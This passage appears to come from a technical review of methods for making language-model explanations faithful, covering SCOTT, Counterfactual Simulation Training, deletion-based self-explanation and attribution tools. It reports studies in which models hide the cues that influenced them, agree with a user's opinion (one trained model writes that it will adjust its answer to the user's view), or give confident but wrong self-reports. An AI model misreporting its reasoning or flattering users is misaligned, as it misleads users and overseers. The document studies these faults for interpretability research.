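SCOTT's student writes its rationale before its answer, so that the answer can depend on the rationale. Wang and colleagues trained this student on two kinds of example. The first, used in ordinary distillation, is the teacher's rationale followed by the correct answer.

For the second kind, the researchers gave the teacher a wrong answer as if it were right and had it write a rationale, r′. They then gave the student the question and r′, and trained it to produce the wrong answer. Only the words of the answer count towards this part of the loss:

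L_counterfactual = −Σ log P(next word of the wrong answer | q, r′, earlier words)

The total loss is the sum of this loss and the ordinary one. For the guitar pair, the student would see "Playing guitar is making music" followed by "contradiction" in one example, and "The man might only be pretending to play" followed by "neutral" in another. The word "nobody" appears in both examples, so the student cannot use it to predict the answer.

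Each example has a marker that shows the student whether it is factual or counterfactual. On a yes-or-no question, the student could use its shortcut and reverse the answer whenever it sees the counterfactual marker, without reading the rationale. With five options, the marker rules out only one answer, so the student still needs the rationale to choose among the other four.

The results suggest that the students did not rely on this trick alone. The researchers trained T5 students with 3 billion parameters on four datasets and measured how much the students' rationales helped another model predict their answers. Students trained on contrastive rationales generally scored higher than those trained on greedy ones, and adding the counterfactual examples raised scores further. All the distilled students had similar accuracy. However, the researchers did not adjust the score for leakage.

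In a more direct test, Wang and colleagues replaced half the words or word pieces in each student's rationale with random ones. For a student trained on human rationales, accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell by as little as 1.1 points, so its answers depended little on its rationales. This student was also slightly more accurate than the others, which they attribute to shortcuts. Accuracy fell more for students trained on contrastive rationales, and further still when counterfactual training was added.

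The researchers also replaced the students' rationales with ones the teacher had written for the correct answer, and the students with counterfactual training improved most. A person could therefore correct such a student's answer by correcting its rationale, which would not work if the student ignored its rationales. But the student may use only the conclusion in the new rationale, and may have learned to do so from the counterfactual examples.

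Larger students were more accurate, but their rationales helped the observer less. A larger model can answer more questions without a rationale, so it has less need to use one. Larger models can still be better at other kinds of self-explanation. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked general-purpose models to edit an input just enough to change their own prediction, and larger models succeeded much more often. That test measures how well a model can identify what its prediction depends on, rather than whether it relies on a rationale.

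*Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) pursued the same goal as SCOTT with a method called FRODO. Cheah and colleagues describe one part that learns to prefer correct reasoning over deliberately wrong or irrelevant reasoning, and a second that learns to base its answer on the reasoning. *Honey, I Shrunk the Language Model* (Hendriks, Spitzer and colleagues, 2025) compared SCOTT's kind of training with multi-task training in a study with 117 participants.

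Making rationales look better is a separate aim from making answers follow them. In *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation*, Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues (2023) trained small T5 students with rewards for rationales that were plausible, not repetitive and supportive of the correct answer. None of these rewards depends on how the student reached its answer. Annotators preferred the new rationales alone on 67% to 83% of questions, depending on the dataset.

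### Training a model to name the word that mattered

A teacher's rationales cannot teach a student to report its own shortcuts. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, instead derived training explanations from the model's own behaviour. They used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu-2, a general-purpose model, on three classification tasks: sentiment in social media posts, inference on SNLI, and news topics.

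They hid each word w of the input in turn and measured how far the probability of the model's prediction ŷ fell:

influence(w) = P(ŷ | x) − P(ŷ | x without w)

The training treated the word with the most influence on the model's prediction as the correct explanation. If the model labels "I hate waking up early" negative mainly because of "hate", it learns to answer "hate" when asked for the most important word. In two other formats, it learned to return the sentence with that word either blanked out or replaced in a way that should change the prediction. A student that relies on "nobody" would be trained to answer "nobody", which ordinary rationale training discourages.

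This trains the model to report accurately, since it explains its answer after giving it. The test also uses deletion, and an explanation passes if removing the word it names changes the prediction. The table gives results for the format in which the model names a word.

| Data | Model | Passed before training | Passed after | Classification accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
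| Sentiment | 7B | 12.0% | 30.0% | 73.7% | 80.4% |
| SNLI | 7B | 19.9% | 45.7% | 76.0% | 68.5% |
| News topics | 7B | 24.8% | 19.9% | 75.0% | 53.2% |
| Sentiment | 13B | 14.0% | 25.5% | 71.2% | 78.8% |
| SNLI | 13B | 17.7% | 29.9% | 81.4% | 65.3% |
| News topics | 13B | 18.5% | 28.1% | 81.5% | 59.7% |

The trained models' pass rate of 30% on sentiment was close to the best a one-word explanation could do. A model can correctly name the most important word and still fail, because removing a single word often leaves the prediction unchanged. On 1,000 training posts, the words chosen by the deletion method itself passed only 34.2% of the time for the smaller model and 30.4% for the larger one.

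The changes in accuracy are more troubling. Doi and colleagues consider them insignificant, but accuracy fell by 16 points for the larger model on SNLI and by about 22 points for both models on news topics. A model that has become less certain may change its prediction more easily when any word is removed, which would raise its pass rate without improving its explanations. This cannot fully explain the results, because the smaller model's pass rate on news topics fell along with its accuracy.

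### Training a model to admit an influence

A single word can identify a shortcut, but it cannot explain how the model used it. Hase and Potts trained models to report influences in their written reasoning, using a method called Counterfactual Simulation Training. It works as follows:

1. Add a cue to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one answer, and run the model with and without the cue.
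2. Show a second model, the simulator, the question with the cue and the first model's reasoning and answer. Ask it to predict what the first model answers without the cue.
3. If the prediction is wrong, have an untrained copy of the first model rewrite the reasoning to state the influence of the cue. Try up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly.
4. Train the first model to make the successful reasoning more probable and the unsuccessful reasoning less probable.
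5. Repeat the process from the second run onwards, for up to six rounds.

If r⁺ and y⁺ are the successful reasoning and its answer, and r⁻ and y⁻ the unsuccessful ones, the loss is approximately:

L = −R log P(r⁺, y⁺ | x) − 0.4 R log(1 − P(r⁻, y⁻ | x))

The weight R is larger when the reasoning determines whether the prediction is right or wrong. The method does not penalise a model for deferring to the professor, as long as the model writes that it is doing so. It therefore trains the model to report accurately, even though the reasoning comes before the answer.

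After gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, was trained on SNLI, the simulator detected 87% of influenced answers, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. Across four datasets, a score that balances detections against false alarms rose by 31 to 48 points. A simulator that saw the answer but not the reasoning hardly improved, so most of the gain came from the model's written reasoning.

In one example, a woman asked whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut and said she thought it was not. The model agreed with her both before and after training. Before training, its reasoning treated the matter as minor and did not mention her opinion as an influence. After training, it first argued that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate, then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective".

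The gains were much smaller when a language model wrote more varied changes to the questions. On SNLI, the benefit of reading the reasoning rose only from 1.5 to 2.4 percentage points. Hase and Potts think one reason may be that the model has no information about which features it will need to explain. In a further experiment, they put the cue only in the second version of the question, so the model had to say in advance how the cue would affect it and could only guess which cue to discuss. The word "nobody" is probably closer to this harder case than to the professor's remark, because nothing about it signals that it needs explaining.

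Cheah and colleagues used a simpler reward for explanations written after the answer. They ran the insertion test with either a word or a user's opinion. The reward was 1 if the explanation mentioned an insertion that changed the answer or omitted one that did not, and 0 otherwise. They trained two models with 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, partly on e-SNLI. They then measured the correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. The correlation rose from near zero to 0.40 and 0.54 for inserted words, and to 0.61 and 0.66 for opinions.

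They also trained models to answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models became fairly good at this, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.66, but their explanations still tended not to mention the insertions. A model may therefore detect an influence when asked directly but leave it out of an ordinary explanation.

### Training on the results of experiments

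All these methods plant a known cue or test single words. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looks for causes that nobody planted. The paper's system runs a model on thousands of real user prompts and looks for surprising behaviour. An investigating model then edits the prompt 5 to 15 times to find the cause.

Google's Gemma model misdescribed the range of the function randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the parameters "a" and "b" reduced the errors to 1 in 30. The model apparently relied on the original names, which suggest a maximum and a minimum, although the code did not use the parameters that way.

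Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models, with 8 and 397 billion parameters, to explain such behaviour. The models learned to write reports listing the causes, the experiments that supported them and the explanations those experiments ruled out. This method also trains models to report accurately, and it covers far more kinds of cause than Counterfactual Simulation Training.

The researchers first tested whether the models would name a planted cue as the reason for an answer. The table shows how often they did, with separate results for cases where the cue had changed the answer and cases where it had made little difference.

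| Model | Training | User's opinion mattered | User's opinion did not matter | Other cue mattered | Other cue did not matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Before | 1% | 1% | 9% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | After | 84% | 82% | 59% | 58% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Before | 0% | 0% | 38% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | After | 61% | 31% | 70% | 29% |

The smaller model learned to attribute its answers to the cue, but not to identify when the cue had affected them. A study that counted only these admissions would have found a large improvement in the model's honesty. The larger model learned to tell the cases apart, and its overall accuracy rose from 59% to 68%, but it also made many more false admissions.

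In the second test, five observer models read the explanations and predicted whether particular edits would change the behaviour. Explanations from the untrained models did not help. Those from the trained models named specific causes with confidence but were often wrong. They still helped weak observers, but strong observers already predicted well from the conversation and did worse when they trusted the explanations. A developer who tests only with a weak observer could conclude that training had worked.

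Training the models to predict the result of a single edit with a yes-or-no answer worked better. Both models improved on new conversations and on planted cues. But a different model trained on the same examples could predict the first model's behaviour just as well. The researchers therefore found no evidence that the model was using special access to its own computation. It may have learned general facts about its habits, such as a tendency to agree with users, which can be true overall but wrong about a particular answer.

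### Obeying a wrong rationale

A student that follows its rationales will also follow the bad ones. Suppose its rationales support the right answer on 800 of 1,000 questions, while a shortcut gives the right answer on 900. A student that always follows its rationales would make 200 mistakes, twice as many as one that always uses the shortcut, though it would be easier to correct.

SCOTT's students largely avoided this loss of accuracy, scoring close to the other distilled students. Either their rationales were good enough or they still used the question when a rationale was poor. But rationales often lowered accuracy on the simple classification tasks that Zhu and colleagues studied, so SCOTT's result may not hold for every task.

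Xie and colleagues train students to correct wrong rationales as well as to answer from correct ones. A student that can check a rationale against the question is less likely to be misled by it. But the student must also be able to reject a rationale, so its answer may not always follow from the one it is given. SCOTT's counterfactual examples instead train the student to follow a rationale even when the question shows that the answer it supports is wrong.

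Training a model to report its shortcuts should in principle affect its accuracy less, because the model can report a shortcut and keep using it. Counterfactual Simulation Training usually lowered accuracy by 1 or 2 points. It can also increase the use of shortcuts, because it gives more weight to helpful reports of a shortcut, and a model can make such a report only if it has used one. Hase and Potts found that setting this weight too high made the model follow cues more often, so they chose a value that kept the rate roughly constant for large models.

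### Passing one test and failing another

Faithfulness has no agreed measure, so each method has to train on a proxy. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that the concept does not specify how an explanation should relate to a model, and that different tests assume different relations. A model trained on one test may therefore become more faithful only in the sense that test measures. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) treats existing measures as proxies for faithfulness and argues for using several.

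The methods above show how gains can be specific to one test. Doi and colleagues deleted words both to choose their training targets and to judge the results. They considered whether the models had merely learned a trick for this test, and found that the words in successful explanations varied sensibly with the task. A model trained on sentiment named words such as "hate" for posts and words such as "Iraq" and "Google" for news. This is mild evidence that the model wasn't using a fixed list of words, but it could still have learned which words usually matter in each kind of text rather than which word affected its own answer.

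Cheah and colleagues' reward depends only on whether an explanation mentions the inserted word. Training with this reward led the models to write shorter explanations, especially when they treated the insertion as unimportant. Short explanations reduce the risk of a false mention, but they can leave out context that a reader needs. The researchers did not find that the models copied more of the input to earn the reward. They also balanced the data so that a model would gain nothing by always or never mentioning the insertion.

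Transfer to new tasks was also limited. In Doi and colleagues' experiments, training the larger model to name words in posts raised its pass rate by 7.2 points on SNLI and 4.4 on news topics, but the two sentence-editing formats did not transfer reliably. Training transferred more between formats, so a model that had learned to name an important word also became better at editing it.

Cheah and colleagues found that training on inserted words transferred only weakly to users' opinions in the Llama model, with a correlation of 0.18, and not at all in the Qwen model. Training on opinions did not help either model with inserted words. Both models did transfer what they learned to new datasets when the type of insertion stayed the same.

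Hase and Potts's method worked well on new cues and datasets, but not on cues against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. When they trained a Qwen model on these cues, it learned the training examples perfectly, but its score on new questions rose only from 53% to 57%. For cues in favour of an answer, the score rose from 34% to 72%. Training on cues did not improve explanations of the more varied changes, nor did training on those changes improve explanations of cues.

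### Explaining a model that has changed

Another difficulty is that training a student to report its behaviour accurately can change that behaviour. If the student relied on "nobody" when the researchers prepared its training explanations but relies on "making music" afterwards, the explanations now describe an earlier version of it. Ordinary labels do not have this problem, because the right answer to the guitar pair does not depend on the student.

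Before training, Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions changed each model's answers, and they did not update the records. They acknowledge that part of the measured gain may come from the models' decisions moving towards those records, rather than from better explanations. Hase and Potts avoid much of this problem by running the model again in every round.

In one experiment, Karvonen and colleagues penalised the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model whenever its ordinary responses moved away from those of the original model. Its behaviour barely changed, and it predicted the effects of edits about as well as it did without the penalty. A developer could use this approach to add explanations to a finished classifier without changing its answers, though the classifier would also keep any shortcuts it had learned.

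## Comparing rationale-trained students with explained black-box classifiers

A developer who wants explanations can train a student to write them, or can keep a classifier that returns only labels and examine it with other tools, usually feature attribution or a simpler substitute model that imitates the classifier. A rationale-trained student is easier to explain only if people learn more from the rationales it writes than they would from these tools.

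### Scoring the words in the input

Doi and colleagues used occlusion, the simplest form of feature attribution, to find the most influential word. They hid one word at a time and measured how far the probability of the predicted label fell.

SHAP, a widely used alternative, also considers what happens when other words are missing. For an input of n words, the score of word i is:

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × ( f(S and i) − f(S) ), summed over every set S of the other words

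Here f(S) is the probability of the label when only the words in S are visible, and |S| is their number. The formula gives the average effect of revealing word i when the words are revealed in random order. As *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) explains, the scores add up exactly to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, but the exact calculation soon becomes impractical as texts get longer. The eleven words of the guitar pair have 2,048 combinations, and a fifty-word text has more than a quadrillion, so SHAP samples them. LIME, another common method, hides random combinations of words and fits a linear formula to the results.

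Suppose three classifiers each give "contradiction" a probability of 90% for the guitar pair, and 30% when both "playing guitar" and "nobody" are hidden. The first relies only on "nobody". The second compares the sentences and needs both phrases, because the contradiction depends on what the man is doing and who is supposed to be making music. The third adds 30 percentage points for each phrase without relating them.

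| Classifier | Only "playing guitar" visible | Only "nobody" visible | Occlusion scores (guitar, nobody) | SHAP scores (guitar, nobody) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on "nobody" | 30% | 90% | 0, 60 | 0, 60 |
| Compares the sentences | 30% | 30% | 60, 60 | 30, 30 |
| Adds two separate cues | 60% | 60% | 30, 30 | 30, 30 |

The zero for "playing guitar" is the evidence of a shortcut. A high score for "nobody" is not, because a classifier that compares the sentences also needs that word. SHAP cannot distinguish the classifier that compares from the one that adds two cues. Occlusion can in this case, but it can miss redundant cues. If a review calls a film both "dull" and "boring" and either word is enough for a negative prediction, hiding one changes nothing, so occlusion gives both words a score of zero.

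The scores also depend on how the developer hides a word. Deleting "nobody" turns the hypothesis into the ungrammatical "is making music", while replacing it with "somebody" should change the label to entailment. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every attribution method rests on such choices, and that a study should report them along with its scores. They also warn against reading most attribution scores as causal effects. An occlusion score does measure the effect of one edit on the classifier's output, but a different edit to the same word could have a different effect.

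### When attribution methods disagree

Attribution methods often give developers conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5. They also cite a proof that no method can have every desirable property, so some disagreement is unavoidable.

Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, measured how much five explanation methods agreed on a classifier that treats each medical abstract as a premise and descriptions of disease categories as hypotheses. They took the 20 words or word pieces that each method scored highest. For each pair of methods, they then divided the number that both chose by the number that either chose. The average was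 0.27, which means that two methods typically shared eight or nine of their 20 choices. Values for individual pairs ranged from 0.036 to 0.529.

The researchers conclude that the methods agree more when the classifier performs well. Agreement was lowest, at 0.17, for a vague "general" category in which the classifier got only 6% of abstracts right. But they measured agreement on one abstract from each of the five categories, so the difference could come from the particular texts.

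The examples also show why attribution is useful. In one, the classifier had labelled a study of outpatient lung biopsies as being about tumours. SHAP gave most of the weight to the word "biopsy", which suggests the classifier was reacting to a word that often appears in cancer research. A developer could test this by replacing the word. A student model trained on a teacher's rationales would probably have produced a rationale about tumours instead of identifying that word.

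Attribution methods can also have biases of their own. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained two kinds of classifier on meaningless 20-item sequences, such as random full stops and commas, with random labels. There was nothing to learn, so the item with the highest score should have been equally likely to appear anywhere. Yet all six attribution methods showed systematic biases. One simple gradient method, which measures how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in each item, was strongly biased towards the start of the sequence for one of the classifiers.

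Some of these preferences may belong to the classifiers, in which case the attributions reflect them correctly. But the methods disagreed about the same classifier, so they can't all have been right. Two standard faithfulness scores, which measure how the prediction changes when the top item is removed or kept alone, were close to zero for every method and did not identify the most biased one. Disagreement between the methods was a more useful sign of bias. In all six combinations of classifier and dataset, the method that differed most from the others in the positions it chose also had the strongest position bias.

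A developer can therefore run several explanation methods and distrust a result that disagrees with the others, although this takes more computation. Occlusion runs the classifier once for each word, while Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues used 1,000 altered versions of each text for SHAP and the same number for LIME.

### Imitating the classifier with a simpler model

A substitute model learns to reproduce the classifier's predictions, whether or not they are correct, and people then inspect the substitute. A common choice is a linear model, which gives every word a fixed weight and adds up the weights of the words in the text:

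score(text) = baseline + Σ weight(w), summed over the words w in the text

Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2022), in *Model Distillation for Faithful Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, trained linear student models to imitate three neural networks that assign diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital discharge notes. They trained a separate student for each code, which took minutes on an ordinary processor. To explain a prediction, they picked the four-word phrase with the highest average weight and showed it with five words on either side.

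The students ranked codes much as the networks did, with rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.84. For two of the networks, a linear model trained on the true codes instead of the network's predictions had correlations of only 0.04 and 0.20. The students were worse at reproducing the networks' yes-or-no decisions, scoring between 0.42 and 0.59 on a measure that balances missed codes against false ones, where 1 is perfect agreement.

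Wood-Doughty and colleagues suggest checking that the student and the network agree on a prediction before using one to explain the other. This is sensible, but two models can agree for different reasons. For a diagnosis of depression, one network highlighted a passage that mentioned a suicide attempt and depression, while its student highlighted a passage about being "evaluated by psychiatry". *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) examines models that make the same predictions, and puts much of the disagreement between their feature attributions down to the type of model.

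A linear substitute could explain the classifier's answer on the guitar pair by a shortcut that the classifier does not use. Suppose the classifier compares the two sentences properly. It will still usually answer "contradiction" when the hypothesis contains "nobody", because nearly all such hypotheses in SNLI are contradictions. A linear model cannot represent a relation between "playing guitar" and "making music", so it will imitate those answers by giving "nobody" a large weight. It will then agree with the classifier on the guitar pair, but its explanation will be a word that was not enough on its own to determine the classifier's answer. Training the substitute on changed pairs, such as the sleeping man with "Nobody is making music", would make this mistake less likely.

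The table shows the explanations for a model that relies on the word "nobody" and for one that compares the sentences. The last column assumes that each model has also learned to write rationales.

| How the model chooses the label | SHAP | Linear substitute | Rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| From "nobody" alone | "Nobody" 60, "playing guitar" 0 | "Nobody" indicates contradiction | "Playing guitar is making music" |
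| By comparing the sentences | "Nobody" 30, "playing guitar" 30 | "Nobody" indicates contradiction | "Playing guitar is making music" |

Only the SHAP scores distinguish the two models. However, a person checking the answer would want to know why playing guitar is relevant to the hypothesis, and only the rationale explains that.

A rationale-trained student is also a classifier, so a developer can apply occlusion or SHAP to its labels and compare the scores with its written rationales. Computing the scores takes as much computation for a multi-task student as for a label-only classifier. A rationale-first student has to generate a new rationale for every altered input, because hiding a word may affect the answer through the rationale.

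### Attributions and rationales in the same test

Hong and Roth compared the two kinds of explanation in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026). They turned attribution scores into sentences, such as "The most important token for the model's prediction is 'Arthur'", so that both kinds were in words. They then measured how much each explanation helped another model, GPT-5-mini, predict what the explained model would do next.

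The researchers used 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about a single passage. In the first phase, GPT-5-mini saw one question, the explained model's answer to it and the second question, then predicted the explained model's answer to the second. In the second phase, it made the prediction again with an explanation of the first answer. The table gives the percentage-point change between phases in how often GPT-5-mini's prediction exactly matched the explained model's answer.

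| Explanation of the first answer | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence, quoted | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Model's own explanation, after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Model's own reasoning, before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

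The model's own words were the most helpful explanation when it wrote them before its answer. When it wrote them afterwards, as a label-first student does, a quoted sentence chosen by attribution was far more helpful. Fluency made little difference, since the rewritten attributions read more smoothly than the quotations but were much less useful.

Part of the gain probably came from information about the passage rather than about the model. The prompts in the paper's appendix give GPT-5-mini the questions and the first answer but not the passage, so a quoted sentence supplies facts it would otherwise lack. Even a randomly chosen sentence raised its accuracy on Llama by 4.5 points. One follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. GPT-5-mini first guessed 1890. After reading in the explained model's step-by-step reasoning that the passage mentioned an Office of Western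 Medicine but not an Eastern one, it correctly predicted that the model would give no answer.

GPT-5-mini also predicted a model's answers better when given reasoning from one of the other two models, which provided between 79% and 98% of the benefit of the model's own reasoning. As in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, most of the benefit seems to come from a sensible account of the task.

The size of the attribution gains depended on the observer. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini as the observer, the quoted sentence improved predictions of Llama by only 3.9 points, while the reasoning still improved them by 17.9.

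The result favours reasoning written before the answer, but it is weak evidence about small student models. The explained models were general-purpose models that explained themselves when instructed to, and they answered questions by copying spans of text instead of choosing labels. When Poché and colleagues tested explanations of text classifiers, neither attributions nor rationales helped observers much.

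### What people thought of four students

Hendriks and colleagues asked people to judge student models trained on rationales. The teacher, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, explained the answers to commonsense questions. The researchers trained T5 students in four ways: with multi-task training, SCOTT's counterfactual training, both, and both on explanations that the teacher had first criticised and revised.

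Each of 117 participants rated 12 explanations, three from each student, on a five-point scale. They judged whether each explanation was plausible, understandable, complete and satisfying, and whether it showed why the student gave one answer rather than another. The table gives each student's average rating and accuracy relative to the student given only counterfactual training, whose ratings averaged about 4.

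| Training | Average rating | Accuracy, 220 million parameters | Accuracy, 770 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| Multi-task | +0.14 | +12.7 points | +6.2 points |
| Both | +0.11 | +7.9 points | +6.5 points |
| Both, with revised explanations | +0.28 | +10.3 points | +4.3 points |

The student with the highest ratings was not the most accurate at either size. Most of its advantage came from the revised explanations, since combining the two training methods without them did not improve on multi-task training. Students differed significantly only in their ratings for completeness and for explaining the choice over the alternatives, and the effects were small. When revising explanations, the teacher tended to add context and discuss the other options more, and the student apparently learned to do the same.

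Hendriks and colleagues found that people rated explanations from multi-task training slightly higher than those from counterfactual training, even though a multi-task student's rationale cannot influence its answer. They consider this result to be at odds with SCOTT's, but the two studies measured different things. SCOTT's developers wanted answers that follow from their rationales, which participants could not judge by reading them.

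Participants saw only explanations of correct answers, which kept the students' mistakes from affecting the ratings but excluded the cases where a convincing explanation could do the most harm. The study did not include a label-only classifier, with or without attributions, or test faithfulness. It can therefore help a developer choose between rationale-trained students, but it cannot show that any of them is easier to explain than a black box.

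### Whose answer the explanation describes

A student can explain its own answers or those of another model. The linear students that assign medical codes explain a neural network. If a hospital acts on the network's codes, the student's weights are useful only as far as the student matches the network. If it acts on the student's codes instead, the weights show exactly how each score arose, but the codes are less accurate. On a measure of agreement with the true codes where 1 is perfect, one network scored 0.54 and its student scored 0.33.

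The language model trained by Pan and colleagues in August 2026 combines the two roles. Its training data came from a statistical model that estimated how much taking advanced mathematics would change a pupil's chance of going to a four-year college. The researchers broke each estimate into a baseline, which was the average benefit of 22.9 percentage points, contributions from the pupil's characteristics, and a remainder. For one pupil, attending a private school lowered the estimate by 4.6 points and high mathematics achievement lowered it by 4.1, while below-average family income and status raised it by 3.8 and the pupil's own expectations raised it by 3.1. An interaction between achievement and school climate lowered it by 1.6, and the remainder added 2.0, giving an estimate of 21.5 points.

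A larger language model turned these figures into prose. A student model with about 2 billion active parameters then learned to produce an estimate, a breakdown, an explanation and a recommendation from the pupil's characteristics alone.

The student learns from a better source than most rationale-trained models do, because its example explanations describe a calculation that a statistical model actually made, unlike the human-written ones in e-SNLI. But the student replaces that statistical model when it is in use. A user who reads that family income raised an estimate by 3.8 points may not realise that the student generated this figure as text.

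Pan and colleagues check explanations in four ways:

1. The contributions must add up to the estimate, and every number in the prose must appear in the breakdown.
2. The characteristics that the explanation cites must be ones that really influence the result.
3. The recommendation must match the correct one or, with real data, the statistical model's.
4. A separate count records how often the student recommends the course to pupils it would harm.

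Training examples had to pass the audit before the student saw them. The student's own outputs received no such correction.

In simulations, where the researchers knew the true effects, a student trained on those effects gave estimates that correlated with the truth at 0.91 to 0.93, and it never cited an irrelevant characteristic. The researchers describe this step as nearly lossless. When the student learned from a realistic statistical model instead, the correlation fell to about 0.72, and about a quarter of the characteristics it cited were irrelevant. The statistical model had nearly the same faults. The student's prose passed the check on its numbers 99.8% of the time in both conditions, so the writing did not reveal the drop in accuracy.

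The losses were larger for rare cases. In a simulation where the course harmed only about 3% of pupils, even the student model trained on the true effects recommended the course to 29% of the pupils it would harm. The student model trained on realistic estimates recommended it to all of them, compared with 93% for the statistical model.

The results were similar on real school records. The student model's estimates correlated with the statistical model's at 0.71, and it named the same most important characteristic for 81% of pupils. The statistical model advised 34 of 1,834 pupils against the course, but the student model recommended it to everyone. Their recommendations still agreed 98.1% of the time, the same rate as if the student model had ignored the pupils' characteristics. The explanations' 98.8% pass rate did not reveal these errors because the check compares the prose with the student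 model's own breakdown, not the statistical model's.

Generating the student's roughly 7,300 training explanations cost less than $4, and training it took 35 minutes on a powerful laptop. It produces each estimate and explanation in about ten seconds without an internet connection, so a school could use it without sending pupils' records to another company. But someone who wants to know why the statistical model gave an estimate would do better to read the original breakdown.

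### The approaches side by side

The table gives the results for each approach. "No direct evidence" marks cells that could be filled only by guessing from a different design. Figures marked with an asterisk come from general-purpose models, so they may not apply to small students or ordinary classifiers.

| Approach | Ease of reading | Help in predicting the model | Causal guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
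| Black-box classifier with feature attribution | No direct evidence | Quoted sentences added 10 to 17 points, single words almost nothing* | Occlusion measures the effect of one particular edit | One run per word for occlusion; 1,000 altered texts for SHAP or LIME in one study |
| Black-box classifier with a linear substitute | No direct evidence | No direct evidence | Exact for the substitute, none for the classifier | Minutes of training per label |
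| Multi-task student | Rated about 4 out of 5 | Explanations that didn't leak the label tended to mislead another model | None, because the label never depends on the rationale | Rationales for the training data; no extra cost for a label alone |
| Label-first student | Raters accepted 90% of one model's explanations on e-SNLI | Explanations after the answer added 3 to 4 points* | None, because the label comes first | Rationales for the training data; the user can stop after the label |
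| Rationale-first student | Rated about 4 out of 5 after counterfactual training | Reasoning before the answer added 18 to 24 points* | The answer can depend on the rationale, but needs testing | A rationale for every answer |
| Free-text pipeline | No direct evidence | No direct evidence | The second model sees the input only through the rationale | Two models, and lower accuracy on some tasks |
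| Select-then-predict model | No direct evidence | No direct evidence | Unselected words cannot reach the predictor, but the selection can carry a code | Two networks, and lower accuracy on some tasks |
| Student that narrates a statistical model | No direct evidence | No direct evidence | None for the student's own estimate | 35 minutes of training and about ten seconds per answer |
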